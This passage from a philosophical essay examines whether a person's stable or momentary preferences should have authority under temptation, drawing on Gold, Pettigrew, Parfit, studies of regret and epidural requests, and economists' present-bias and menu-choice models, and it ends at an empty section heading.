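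However, Gold concedes that instrumental reasoning can't show that the viewer should identify with the person. Such reasoning begins with an agent's ends, and the slice and the person have different ends. To show that identifying with the person has better results, we would have to evaluate the results from somebody's point of view, and whose point of view to use is the question at issue. Gold also points out that an argument from good results may extend beyond the person. If the viewer should care about her later slices because her choice affects them, she may have to care about other people's slices for the same reason.

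Gold suggests that we might find a reason outside instrumental rationality. Many projects take years, and ends such as staying healthy make sense only for someone who persists, so perhaps people must see themselves as persisting over time to be agents at all. But as she notes, some projects might lead a person to identify with a group instead. It also seems doubtful that the viewer would stop being an agent if she ignored her longer-term self for one afternoon.

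The theory also leaves open how to determine what the person over time prefers. If her ranking is just the viewer's ranking at t1 and t3, we have assumed that the stable preference is authoritative. If it should also reflect the ranking at t2, we need a way to combine the two rankings.

### Adding up the scores

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) assigns utilities to each of an agent's past, present and future selves. These are numbers measuring how strongly that self values each outcome. He proposes that the self making a decision should use a weighted average of all these utilities.

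Applied to the viewer, with the scores used earlier and equal weights for the three periods, the method favours one episode.

| Outcome | t1 | t2 | t3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0, no episodes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| O1, one episode | 14 | 26 | 14 | 54 |
| O2, two episodes | 9 | 30 | 9 | 48 |

Unlike McClennen's test, this method can rank O1 and O2, because it counts how much better one outcome is than another. The second episode gains the viewer 4 points at t2 but loses her 5 at t1 and another 5 at t3. If we multiply the weight of the tempted period by k, the totals become 28 + 26k for one episode and 18 + 30k for two. Two episodes have the higher total when k is greater than 2.5.

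The scores are invented, so the margin of 54 to 48 isn't evidence that real viewers should stop. But the example shows that to judge whether they should, we would need to know, among other things, how strong their preferences are at different times and how much each period should count.

### Comparing strength across periods

Pettigrew measures the strength of a person's preferences by the risks she would take. The viewer's scores at t1 imply that she is indifferent between watching nothing for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of O1 and an 80% chance of O2. Her scores at t2 imply that she is indifferent between O1 for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of O2 and a 20% chance of O0. Such choices show how the outcomes compare at a single time, but not whether a point at t2 is worth the same as a point at t1.

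How we scale the scores at each time makes a large difference to the result. If we divide all the scores at t2 by four, to 2.5, 6.5 and 7.5, the viewer would accept the same gambles as before. But with equal weights, one episode now beats two by 34.5 to 25.5, and two episodes win only if the tempted period weighs more than ten times as much as each of the others. If we multiply the original scores at t2 by three, two episodes win by 108 to 106 with equal weights.

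One proposal gives everyone's worst outcome a score of 0 and their best outcome a score of 1. Pettigrew rejects this because a person could then change how much she values ordinary things just by imagining extraordinary ones. Someone who thought up a more horrible form of torture would have a new worst outcome, so her score for a lemon ice cream would rise.

Another proposal, from the economist John Harsanyi, relies on empathy. We would ask the viewer whether she would rather be herself at t1 with no episodes or herself at t2 with one. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this for selves very unlike their present one, such as the parent they might become. The comparison seems easier for someone who has been through the same temptation on many afternoons, but she still has to make it in one mood or the other.

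Pettigrew's own solution is to have people compare differences in value. The viewer might judge, for example, that the value of two episodes to her has risen since t1 by as much as the difference in value between two other outcomes at t1. Two such judgements, about different outcomes, are enough to put her values at both times on one scale. He considers this reasonable to ask of people. It is less demanding than asking how intense a desire is in absolute terms, but the viewer may not make the same comparisons at t2 as at t3.

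He also shows that a common unit isn't always enough, because the choice can affect which selves will exist. If the viewer never starts the show, she is never tempted. Suppose we subtract 30 from every score she has while tempted, which doesn't change any of her preferences at t2. One episode then scores 14 − 4 + 14, or 24, while watching nothing still scores 30 because she has her ordinary preferences throughout. By this method she should choose O0, even though she prefers O1 to O0 at every time. To avoid this, we must also settle which score at t2 counts as equal to zero at t1.

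### How much each period should count

With a common scale, we still need to choose the weights. The blog post *Choosing for changing selves I* argues that a person has something like a moral duty to give some weight to her future selves, because her decisions affect them. That is a plausible reason for the viewer to consider how she will feel at t3. But if the duty is moral, a viewer who ignores it is inconsiderate towards her later self, without necessarily serving her own ends badly.

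Pettigrew has two objections to equal weights, though they may seem the fairest choice. A person may feel alienated from her decisions if they depend as much on selves decades away as on what she cares about now. Equal weights can also make it too easy to abandon one's values. In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between becoming a conservation officer, which suits her values, and becoming a police officer, which would gradually change them. Suppose her past, present and future selves would each give the conservation job 6 points, but would give the police job 2, 2 and 18. With equal weights, the police job wins by 22 to 18. By the same reasoning, someone in an oppressive society might do better to learn to approve of the oppression than to reduce it, a conclusion Pettigrew finds intolerable.

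He therefore thinks it is often reasonable to give more weight to one's present self, and to selves with similar values. This makes sense of Aneri's reluctance to join the police, but it doesn't help much with temptation, because the viewer's present self changes. Suppose she gives three times as much weight to any period in which she has her current ranking. At t1, one episode beats two by 110 to 84. At t2, the extra weight goes to the tempted period, and two episodes beat one by 108 to 106. She would plan to stop after one episode and then watch a second, just as she would if she had never combined her preferences.

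People whose preferences switch like this can also lose money. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers a ticket for *Hamilton* in the morning and one for *In the Heights* in the afternoon. This person pays a little to get the first ticket and a little more to exchange it, and ends up with a ticket they could have had for nothing. Pettigrew denies that this makes them irrational. Preferring *In the Heights* all day would have saved them money, but if they had faced only a single choice, in the morning, they would have chosen worse by their actual morning preferences. This is a fair defence of people whose preferences change, but it gives the viewer no reason to keep to her plan.

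In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that the method offers limited practical guidance, because the weights decide the result and the only rational constraint on them is that they add up to one. Pettigrew discusses which weights are more reasonable, but Burri points out that many other considerations could matter. A viewer who wanted to watch the second episode could usually find weights that favored watching it.

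In the book, Pettigrew argues that temptation usually leaves a person's values unchanged, so he wouldn't use weights to explain why people should resist it, though a later article of his lists combining the preferences of different selves as one possible approach. Someone who takes another chocolate still values her health more than the pleasure, but an urge interferes with the way her values usually guide her actions. He thinks this explains why tempted people feel pulled in two directions. On this view, the viewer's real scores at t2 are still 10, 14 and 9, so one episode comes out best whatever the weights. This fits a viewer who feels torn, but not one who has sincerely come to think the second episode is worth it and presses play without feeling conflicted.

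### Whether a longer-held preference should count for more

An argument that the stable preference deserves more weight because the viewer has it for longer needs a reason for where to start and stop counting. The table counts this preference twice, at t1 and t3, but we could have divided the afternoon differently. Suppose the temptation lasts half an hour, and we count minutes from ten minutes before the first episode ends until ten minutes after the temptation ends. The tempted period then has three times the weight of each of the others, and two episodes win. If we count the whole day instead, one episode wins easily.

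It also has to explain why how long someone has held a preference should matter in itself. A long history can be evidence of what a person cares about, but we may already know that her values have changed. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Brenda, a lifelong atheist, visits the Vatican and sees Michelangelo's *Pietà*. She goes back to it each day and finds God. She is in a car accident on the way home, and calls for a priest on her deathbed. Pettigrew thinks this is permissible because she has genuinely changed. Her atheism lasted far longer than her faith, but that hardly seems a reason to send the priest away.

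But Pettigrew thinks past preferences can still matter. He describes Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise, and to study so that she could support herself while she played. Two weeks ago her values flipped, and she now wants to study physics. She receives a university place and an invitation to join a band on the same day. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to her old ambition because she wouldn't have the university place without the sacrifices her earlier selves made. He compares her to a young woman whose late grandmother gave up a great deal to educate her, and who takes into account her grandmother's wish that she go to university.

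This argument depends on what the earlier selves gave up, not on how long they held their preference. If the viewer worked through lunch so she could watch one episode and still finish on time, she may feel she owes it to her earlier self to stop after one. She would have less reason to feel this if she had wasted the morning, even if she had wanted to finish her work for just as long.

### When the old preference never returns

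The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a well-known example of a lasting change in preferences. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He also tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later, he has become more conservative and asks her to revoke the document.

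We can't choose between the two preferences by asking which one he holds both before and after the change, because the young man's preference never returns. The older man's preference isn't a passing mood, and he might hold it for longer than he was a socialist. If duration decided the matter, the older man might well have the stronger claim.

The result of McClennen's test depends on whether the young man can bind himself. If he can't, a sophisticated young man will foresee that his older self will keep the land. A resolute one would give it away when the time came, but the older man ranks this below keeping the land, so the test doesn't favour it. If he can bind himself, the peasants will get the land either way. Both the younger and the older man would presumably prefer to avoid the legal costs and the strain on the marriage of binding him, so the test favours giving the land away voluntarily.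 It seems strange that the older man's reason to keep to the plan depends on whether his younger self could have forced him to. Thoma's objection also applies, since the older man has changed his mind about the plan.

In Hedden's version of the story, the nobleman makes a donation at each age, and the donations cancel out. McClennen's test works better there, because at both ages he would rather keep all the money.

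Gold treats a lasting change of mind as a separate question. Her solution to temptation works because the person's overall judgement stays the same while the slice's judgement shifts. The Russian's overall judgement has changed, so asking what the person over time should do may only restate the disagreement. Gold also warns that a tempted slice can deceive itself into thinking the person's lasting judgement has changed. Both the older Russian and a tempted viewer might say they have grown wiser. The viewer's old ranking will return within the hour, which is a sign that the viewer was mistaken, but the Russian's wife may never get such a sign about her husband.

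Gold compares time slices to successive governments. Each government can repeal its predecessors' laws, but it can also sign treaties that bind its successors. The arrangement with the wife is a little like a treaty, because it involves someone else and the older man can't undo it alone. This explains how a younger self can bind an older one, but not whether the younger man was entitled to do so.

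Parfit thinks the wife should keep her promise. Normally, a person can release us from a promise we made to them, but Parfit holds that the older man can't do so because he is, in an ethically important sense, not the man she promised. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complex than Parfit thinks, and that his view of identity might be much harder to live by than he allows. For example, if the older man is too different to release his wife from her promise, we might wonder whether he is still bound by his own promises to her, or entitled to the inheritance.

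Pettigrew's weighting supports the young Russian when he signs the document. Pettigrew discusses a similar case in which Fernando can commit a tenth of his future pension to charity, but knows that once he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. Fernando may give his retired self less weight because that self's values are so far from his current ones. Pettigrew adds that if the retired Fernando felt even more strongly, his values would be more distant still and he would get even less weight. But the same reasoning supports the older Russian when he wants the land back, since by then his younger self's socialist values are the distant ones.

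In Burri's reversed example, Fernanda would now like to spend a tenth of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but knows that when she retires she will want to give the money to charity. If preferences are weighted by closeness, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. A similar moral judgment may explain much of our sympathy for the young Russian. If he had been a conservative who foresaw becoming a socialist, and had made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, fewer people would want her to keep the promise.

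## Cases that count against stable preferences

Parfit's Russian never returns to his socialism, so we can learn little from his case about preferences that do come back. In Chrisoula Andreou's childbirth example, the old preference may return and still not be the one to trust. A woman makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Afterwards, she may go back to her earlier view and think she should have done without it.

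Her preferences then reverse and revert as the viewer's do, but it would be odd to call her request a lapse. If Thoma is right that the request may express what she cares about better than her plan did, then giving in can be the rational choice on an account of rationality based on underlying concerns. Thoma counts this as an advantage of the account.

### An epidural in labour

A woman's wish for pain relief during labour is brief because the pain is. Brevity, which made the viewer's preference at t2 look suspicious, counts against a preference only if distorted preferences are more likely to fade quickly than real changes of concern are, and in labour they may not be. If 95% of confused requests for pain relief fade once the pain is over, and so do 95% of sensible ones, then knowing that her request will fade gives the woman no reason to distrust it.

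Her earlier ranking may even be the distorted one, since people discount what is far off and the pain was weeks away when she made her plan. The epidural may look too attractive during labour, or the pain may have looked too small beforehand, and we can't tell which from the reversal alone.

Pain could also cloud her judgement. Wine might be thought to do the same, which is why Gold replaces the wine in Bratman's example with biscuits. Severe pain might make it hard for her to keep other concerns in mind, such as wanting to be fully alert when the baby arrives. But she may be right about how bad the pain is even if she can think of nothing else. To show that her request misrepresents her concerns, we would have to find something she still cares about and is neglecting.

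How such women feel afterwards is some evidence of which preference speaks for them. *Maternal Satisfaction and Pain Control in Women Electing Natural Childbirth* (Kannan, Jamison and Datta, 2001) compared 23 women who planned and had a natural childbirth with 24 who planned one but asked for an epidural during labour. The women who asked for an epidural reported less pain, but 88% of them were less satisfied with the birth than the women who had kept to their plan.

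This does not show that the resolution was right, because a woman can be less satisfied with a birth without wishing she had refused the epidural. The women were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those with harder labours were presumably more likely to ask for one. Kannan and colleagues suggest that longer labours and unexpectedly severe pain may explain part of the result, and both would have been disappointing whatever the women decided. They also mention worries about the baby and a feeling that asking for an epidural was a failure. A woman who had planned to have an epidural would not have felt that she had failed by asking, so to the extent that this feeling explains the result, the resolution caused the regret that is supposed to justify it.

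Hospital staff face the separate question of whether to act on her request. Ben (2019), in *Isn't it a woman's prerogative to change her mind?*, treats this as a problem in medical ethics. Someone could think the woman's earlier plan better expressed her values and still think an anaesthetist should give her the epidural she requests.

### Regretting restraint

Theories of self-control usually assume that people who give in to temptation will later wish they hadn't. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz tested whether people feel this regret years later. They use "hyperopia", the medical term for long-sightedness, to mean giving the future too much weight.

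In one experiment, 124 students read about two people who had chosen desserts a day, a year or five years earlier, one a chocolate cake and the other a fruit salad. The students judged which person now felt more regret, on a scale from 1 (the one who chose cake) to 7 (the one who chose salad). The average rating was at the midpoint, 4.0, for choices made a day earlier, and rose to 4.6 for a year and 5.3 for five years. When 44 train travellers compared a person who had worked and a person who had gone to a celebration, the average rose from 3.3 for yesterday to 5.1 for twenty years ago.

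These were guesses about other people, so Keinan and Kivetz also asked 63 airport travellers and park visitors about their own lives. They randomly assigned each person to recall a time they had chosen work over pleasure or pleasure over work, either in the previous week or at least five years earlier. Participants rated their present feelings from 1 to 7.

| Present feeling | Choice made last week | Choice made five or more years ago |
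|---|---|---|
| Regret at choosing pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Guilt at choosing pleasure | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Regret at choosing work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeling of having missed out by choosing work | 2.9 | 4.3 |

When the choice was from the previous week, people regretted choosing pleasure only slightly more than choosing work, but when it was old, they regretted choosing work much more. Keinan and Kivetz think guilt about indulging fades, while the sense of having missed something persists or grows as people see how many such chances they have passed up.

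The experiment compared different people, so it doesn't show anyone's regret reversing over time. Participants also chose which occasion to recall. People probably forget most evenings they spend working, and one they still remember after five years may well be the one that made them miss a friend's wedding.

A third study partly avoids this problem because all its participants considered the same kind of event. A week after the winter break, 69 students thought about either that break or the previous year's. They rated their agreement that they should have enjoyed themselves, travelled and spent more, and that they should have studied, worked and saved more. The first average minus the second, which is positive when students mainly regretted restraint, was −0.5 for the recent break and 0.7 for the one a year earlier. Regret about restraint was stronger still among 24 alumni looking back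 forty years, though people who attend a fortieth reunion may be those whose lives went well enough that they don't miss the extra studying.

These results cast doubt on the assumption that people favour restraint when they look back. At t3, the viewer regrets the second episode within an hour or so of watching it, when her unfinished work is still in front of her. In ten years, she might not regret it. Bratman's no-regret condition, which he develops in *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint*, avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns regret at the end of the plan. But a plan to spend one's twenties working hard takes years to end, and by then regret may count against the plan.

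How far ahead people imagine looking back on a choice also affects what they choose. Keinan and Kivetz offered 122 students a choice of lottery prize, either a $30 drugstore voucher or a year's subscription to a nightlife and entertainment magazine. Among students who first had to predict which choice they would regret more in ten years, 68% chose the magazine, compared with 34% of those who had to predict their regret a day later. Among students who weren't asked about regret, 40% chose it.

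People therefore seem to think about the near future unless someone prompts them to look further. So the viewer's rankings at t1 and t3 may agree only because she is thinking about this evening both times. A person's preference for work can be stable even if she would stop preferring it after thinking about the next ten years.

But treating the distant view as the authoritative one would be a mistake. Someone looking back after five years no longer has a deadline to meet, and may take for granted whatever the work achieved. Her regret also need not mean that she chose badly. Howard, in *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, imagines selling a five-dollar lottery ticket for twenty dollars, only for the ticket to win. Selling was reasonable given the odds, but regretting it would still make sense. Similarly, someone who regrets missing a party may only be recognizing that she lost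 something good.

Many of the people who expected to regret restraint cited memories or opportunities that don't come back. A second episode is unlikely to become a cherished memory, and the viewer can watch it tomorrow. Keinan and Kivetz accept that some indulgences, such as years of smoking, lead to lasting regret. Their results would worry the viewer more if she had cut short every pleasure for years.

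Some people suspect themselves of being too farsighted and take precautions. Keinan and Kivetz describe earlier work in which Kivetz and Itamar Simonson found that such consumers would choose a luxury as a reward over cash of equal or greater value, explaining that they would only have spent the cash on necessities. They committed to the indulgence while it was some way off, but changed their minds when it was about to arrive. Their temptation was to be prudent, and they used self-binding to make sure they enjoyed themselves.

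### Sticking to an intention one thinks is wrong

Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, argues that someone who makes the effort to resist a temptation need not be acting on what matters to her. On the usual view, exercising self-control means following a motive one judges more valuable than a competing one. Koi proposes that self-control only has to "align one's behaviour with intention in the face of a competing motivation", even if the person thinks the intention is wrong.

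In one of his examples, Jenny is a professional athlete with a history of injuries. She has decided that it would be best to retire, can afford to, and has come to resent her sport. But she keeps training through the pain and sticks to a strict diet and sleep schedule. All this takes even more self-control than it did when she wanted to compete.

Another example is Johnny, whose boss takes out his bad moods on the women in the office. Johnny despises this and feels moved to defend his colleagues. Each time, he holds himself back with effort and watches in silence. He believes his reasons for keeping quiet are only excuses, and he is disgusted with himself.

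If Koi is right, both of them succeed at self-control while acting against their own judgement. Suppose the viewer switches off at t2 after a struggle and feels proud of herself. Her success shows that she can carry out an intention despite a contrary wish, but not that stopping served what she values, because Jenny could feel the same pride after a painful training session.

Jenny's judgement that she should retire is settled, and her intention to train conflicts with it. Neither example is a temptation case in which the momentary preference is right, but Jenny's is easy to turn into one. On a cold morning when her knee hurts, she might badly want to stay in bed. That wish would pass by noon, but it would agree with her considered judgement better than her training plan does. Koi discusses a similar case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a boy called Bruce joins a burglary under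 pressure from his friends, although he thinks he shouldn't. During the break-in he is frightened and has to control himself to keep from running away. His fear may last only a few minutes, but running away would fit what he judged best from the start.

Mele can keep the usual view by saying that Bruce may also care about being brave and finishing what he has started, and that by staying he does what he judges better in that respect. We could similarly say that Jenny values a life of rigorous accomplishment and knows no other way to have one. Koi replies that with enough imagination we can redescribe any case like this, in either direction. For example, a dieter who turns down cake may value its flavour more than her diet, which she keeps to only because of social pressure to be thin. On this description, the diet is the temptation, and she has given in to it.

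Koi uses this to argue that we should define self-control without first working out what a person values most. That would be convenient for a theory of self-control, but it can't settle which of a person's preferences has authority. To settle that, we have to know whether the dieter cares more about the cake or the diet, and we can't infer this from her refusing the cake.

Keeping an intention can still have some value, whatever the intention is. Another of Koi's characters, Andy, has time to do either the laundry or the dishes and thinks them equally worthwhile. He chooses the dishes, then feels drawn to the laundry. Koi thinks it matters that Andy can stick to his choice, because people who keep failing to do what they intend may lose confidence in their ability to act, even on things they care about. The viewer could stop after one episode for this reason. But it also gives Jenny some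 reason to keep training, so it can't show that a resolution expresses a person's values.

### What can keep a preference in place

A preference can last because it reflects a lasting concern, but it can also last for reasons that have little to do with what the person cares about.

Habit is the simplest of these cases. The viewer may rank O1 first every afternoon because she got used to one short break years ago, in a job with a strict manager. People normally go back to their habits once a distraction is over, so we would expect her old ranking to return at t3 whether or not it still suits her. But people often keep habits because they work. If she has looked back over many afternoons and is content with them, she has some evidence that her habit suits her.

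Social pressure can also keep a preference in place. In *Women's expectations about birth, requests for pain relief in labor*, Sutton, Detering and colleagues studied 15 women expecting a first baby and hoping for a natural birth. They note that many women aim to avoid drugs for pain because they are told this is better for them and their baby, although about three-quarters of first-time mothers in Australia use such drugs. A woman who relies on good medical advice is acting on her concern for her child, not yielding to pressure. But a woman who privately doubts the advice and sticks to her plan because she fears what her friends will say may be serving little except her wish for their approval.

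The objection about social pressure applies to momentary preferences too. Bruce joined the burglary because his friends were there, and a woman in labour may ask for an epidural because an impatient relative keeps urging her to. So we can't assume that social pressure explains the lasting preference but not the brief one.

Inexperience seems the most serious of these problems for the woman in Andreou's example. She was well informed, but reading about labour pain is different from feeling it. Howard uses L. A. Paul's term "epistemically transformative" for an experience that one can know only by having it. In one of Howard's cases, patients with recurrent lymphoma agree to very intense chemotherapy and a stem cell transplant because they see death as the only alternative. Afterwards, a significant number say they would not consent again. The researchers who interviewed them concluded that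 no description could have conveyed what the treatment would be like.

Howard is not sure what these patients were missing. Most had probably received some chemotherapy before, and they knew the treatment would be painful but still thought it worthwhile. Perhaps the treatment changed their priorities instead of revealing a fact they had overlooked. Someone who has just been through an ordeal may also give too much weight to avoiding another. Unless the patients' concerns stayed much the same, their change of mind is not good evidence that the earlier preference was poorly informed.

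The National Partnership for Women & Families' survey of American mothers, *Listening to Mothers* (2002), found that experienced mothers were less likely than first-time mothers to use pain medication. We might expect the opposite if inexperience were the main reason why women plan to do without pain relief. The experienced mothers were also less likely to report negative feelings during labour, so they may have had easier births, as later labours tend to be shorter. The comparison therefore doesn't refute the objection, but it shows that knowing what labour is like need not lead a woman to want an epidural.

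It is also unclear whether Andreou's example is a case of temptation. If a woman discovers during her first labour how bad the pain is, her preference may change because of what she has learned. Her later return to her old preference doesn't rule this out, since people can forget how bad a pain was once it stops, and their preferences can revert as a result.

We can set this difficulty aside by supposing that she is having her third child, remembers her earlier labours clearly, and correctly predicted at every stage what she would want. Her request for an epidural during labour could still be a better guide than her earlier resolution to refuse one. She might have made that resolution because, while she was comfortable, she gave too little weight to the pain she remembered.

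### Whether planning gives the earlier preference priority

A defender of stable preferences could reply that people who make plans can't regard a wish that derails their plans as fully their own. In *Managing Temptation*, Williamson (2024) argues for a view of this kind in response to another paper by Andreou. In Williamson's example, someone has thirty days to write a paper and owns an absorbing video game. Each day he would rather play for one more day than write, but he thinks it unacceptable to play for all thirty and write nothing. He sensibly plans to stop after ten days, but on the eleventh he wants to play again.

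Williamson thinks the agent should see this motive as a "foreign force", Andreou's term for a motive that is part of a person's psychology but that she doesn't identify with. Williamson considers several theories of how plans guide action. On one, we assess whole plans instead of single acts, so a desire that leads someone from a good plan to a bad one is one he would rather not have. On another, people who make plans also want to be steadfast, and can't identify with a desire to the extent that it overrides this aim. On a third, the agent shouldn't treat his wish to play on day eleven as a reason, because he would then have the same reason on day twelve and every later day.

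This gives a good account of the gamer. His preferences among the options stay the same all month, and an unwritten paper is unacceptable by those preferences. But Williamson relies on a principle that people should carry out a rational plan when the situation they planned for arrives, provided that their preferences and beliefs haven't changed. The woman's preference has changed by the time she asks for an epidural, and so has the viewer's at t2, so the principle doesn't require either of them to keep to her plan.

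The argument also assumes that the plan was a good one. Jenny thinks her training is a mistake, so the fact that staying in bed would derail it gives her no reason to disown her wish to stay there. If we doubt that the woman's resolution took proper account of her pain, we can't defend the resolution by pointing out that her request conflicts with it.

Thoma can accept all these cases, because a preference can misrepresent a person's underlying concerns whether it lasts an hour or thirty years. We can then check a lasting preference for mistakes due to habit, social pressure and inexperience, just as we check a brief one for mistakes due to fatigue and excitement. But we no longer have a simple rule. The viewer can't conclude that she should stop just because she wanted to stop before and will want to have stopped afterwards.

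### Labour and the second episode

The woman's request seems wiser than the viewer's wish for another episode. Both wishes are brief and predictable, and both may end in regret, so something else must explain the difference.

The two cases may differ in what causes the preference to change. Pain is a reason to want pain relief, and the more pain the woman is in, the more good an epidural will do her. When the first episode ends, the second is about to start, but it usually isn't any better than the viewer expected. A cliffhanger is a partial exception, since it makes her curious and watching the next episode will satisfy her curiosity, but she knew about cliffhangers when she planned her break.

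Keeping her resolution is also much harder for the woman than for the viewer. The woman may have to bear hours of severe pain at the very time she wants to stop it, while the viewer gives up a little fun, which she can have tomorrow. They also lose different things by giving in. The viewer will still have her unfinished work at t3. The woman may lose an experience she had hoped for, and if she was worried about the baby, what she loses depends greatly on whether that worry was well founded.

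Gauthier's "vanishing point" preferences further distinguish the cases. The viewer still wants to watch only one episode tomorrow, but a woman in severe pain would probably say she also wanted relief from pain this bad tomorrow, or for a friend in the same position. Her request would then fit her wider preferences, at least while the pain lasts.

These differences don't always favour the woman's request over her plan, or the viewer's plan over her wish. Another woman might have had epidurals for her first two children and disliked the numbness both times. After thinking carefully about how bad the pain had been, she was sure she would rather have felt the birth. If she resolves to do without an epidural for her third child, and asks for one again, her resolution has a much better claim to reflect what she cares about. A viewer who has worked every evening for months because she fears a manager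 who disapproves of breaks might do well to watch the second episode.

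## How economists choose between the two preferences

Economists judging whether a pension scheme or a tax on sweets makes people better off usually assume that people choose what is best for them. This assumption gives no answer when someone chooses one thing in advance and another on the day. Economists must then decide which of her choices to count, and some defend their decision by claiming that one of the two preferences is truly hers.

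### Present bias

The usual explanation for such reversals is present bias, an extra weight that people give to whatever is happening now. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, discuss the standard model, which values a plan like this:

U = u(now) + β × [δ × u(one period later) + δ² × u(two periods later) + …]

Here u is the value of what the person gets in each period. The ordinary discount factor, δ, reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for each period of delay. The extra factor, β, is below 1 and reduces the value of every future reward once, however far off it is.

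Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1, so that only β matters. Someone can have 10 units of value on day 10 or 15 units on day 11.

| When she considers it | 10 units on day 10 | 15 units on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Day 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

On day 0 both rewards are in the future, so β halves the value of both and she prefers the larger one. On day 10 the smaller reward is immediate and β no longer reduces its value, so she prefers that one, even though she has learned nothing new. If β were 1, she would never reverse, because a day's delay would always reduce a reward's value by the same proportion.

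The scores used earlier for the viewer fit this pattern if β is 0.25. In the morning, the whole coffee break is in the future, so β shrinks all the totals by the same proportion, and she ranks one episode first, none second and two last. At t2, a second episode offers 3 more points of fun immediately but loses her 8 points of work later. She counts those 8 points as only 2, so she keeps watching.

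A β of 0.25 has the same effect on this choice as counting fun four times, and neither shows which of her rankings is distorted. The formula also covers only present and future rewards, so it does not represent her view at t3 of an afternoon that is already over.

### The long-run criterion

Many economists who use this model judge welfare by what they call the long-run criterion, setting β to 1 and leaving δ as it is. By this standard, 15 units on day 11 are better than 10 on day 10 even when day 10 arrives, and the viewer should stop after one episode because she would lose 8 points and gain 3 by watching the second. Whenever present bias causes a reversal, the long-run criterion gives the same ranking as the earlier preference.

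One argument for favoring the preference for the larger reward is that the person holds it from day 0 to day 9 and prefers the smaller reward only on day 10. Bernheim and Rangel object that the result depends on what we count. If we count how often people actually face each kind of decision, the preference for the immediate reward might be more common, since many choices come up only when the reward is at hand. They add that people can choose best in an unusual situation, as when someone understands her options only if they are presented in a particular way.

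Another argument is that distance improves judgement, because a person who chooses in advance is not yet exposed to whatever makes her lose control. Bernheim and Rangel contrast this with the opposite view, that people appreciate a reward properly only up close and think about it too abstractly beforehand. An example would be the woman who underestimates labour pain while planning the birth. They think we can't settle this disagreement from the choices alone.

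Choosing in advance doesn't guarantee a neutral point of view either. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, cite an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. For the same delivery time, the late-afternoon group picked unhealthy snacks more often. Present bias can't explain this, since every snack was a week away. If people's advance choices depend on how hungry they are, the long-run criterion needs a rule about which advance choices to trust.

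Bernheim and Rangel offer a more technical defence. They suggest counting only decisions that settle a person's whole future at once, because a decision made in steps mixes her viewpoints at different times. They prove that, for ordinary budgets, the best plan is then the one she prefers at the first moment. At that moment β reduces the weight on every period except the first, so if that period is short, the plan is close to the one the long-run criterion recommends.

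However, a person's earliest preferences prevail here because we lack information about her later ones. She can't choose what she consumed yesterday, so her choices can't show how she would rank her past consumption. When Bernheim and Rangel allow for every ranking she might have, her later preferences can't overrule her first ones. This may be a sensible way to handle missing information, but it doesn't show that people judge their lives best at the start.

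### Choosing what to be offered

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer instead look at how people choose menus, as a person does when she picks a restaurant before deciding what to eat. Someone who simply likes cake has no reason to avoid a restaurant that serves it, but someone who expects cake to tempt her may prefer a restaurant that serves only salad.

Lipman and Pesendorfer's *Temptation* (2011) explains how such decisions can reveal two rankings. The commitment ranking, u, is how she ranks one-item menus, which commit her to a single outcome. The temptation ranking, v, measures how strongly each item tempts her when she comes to choose. A menu is worth the highest u + v of any item on it, minus the highest v of any item on it. Suppose salad has a u of 5 and a v of 0, while cake has a u of 2 and a v of 2. A menu with only salad is then worth 5, while a menu with both is worth 3.

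| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Salad and cake | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Cake only | 4 | 2 | 2 |

When both are available, she eats the salad, because its u + v is 5 and the cake's is 4. But the menu is worth 2 less to her than salad alone, even though she eats the same thing, because she has to resist the cake. If the cake's v rose to 4, its u + v would be 6 and she would eat it. The menu with both would then be worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as cake alone. As temptation becomes stronger relative to u, the model approaches one in which she never resists and values a menu by correctly predicting that she will give in.

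Resolute choice looked better than watching nothing because it gave the viewer O1, which scored 14 to O0's 10, without any further sacrifice. But if switching off after one episode takes a struggle that lowers her score by more than 4 points, she does better by not starting the show, and her caution no longer looks perverse.

The model doesn't allow for resolute choice in the strict sense, though, because at t2 the viewer always chooses the option with the highest u + v. If she stops, she prefers at t2 to stop, taking temptation into account.

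The ranking u is her stable preference again, measured by a different kind of choice, because she makes the earlier choice before the temptation arrives. It is natural to regard u as her true ranking and v as interference, since she knows the temptation is coming and may give something up to avoid it. Bernheim and Rangel consider using such choices between choices to decide which preference should count, and reject the idea. If we doubt that people judge well from a distance, another decision made from a distance can't remove the doubt, and the same doubt would apply to any further choice about whether to trust that decision.

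The cases that counted against stable preferences illustrate this worry. A woman who would bind herself in advance to refuse an epidural has a commitment ranking that favours refusing it, even if she badly underestimates the pain. Shoppers who commit themselves to a luxury because they expect to become too prudent have a commitment ranking that favours indulgence. In each case, u represents the preference the person acts on when she arranges her options, but that preference may not reflect what she cares about.

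People can prefer short menus for reasons other than temptation. Lipman and Pesendorfer mention related models in which people's choices of menu reflect the regret they expect to feel or the effort of thinking about their options. A viewer who deletes a streaming app may want to avoid the temptation to spend her afternoon watching shows, or she may just be tired of deciding what to watch.

### Counting only choices that agree

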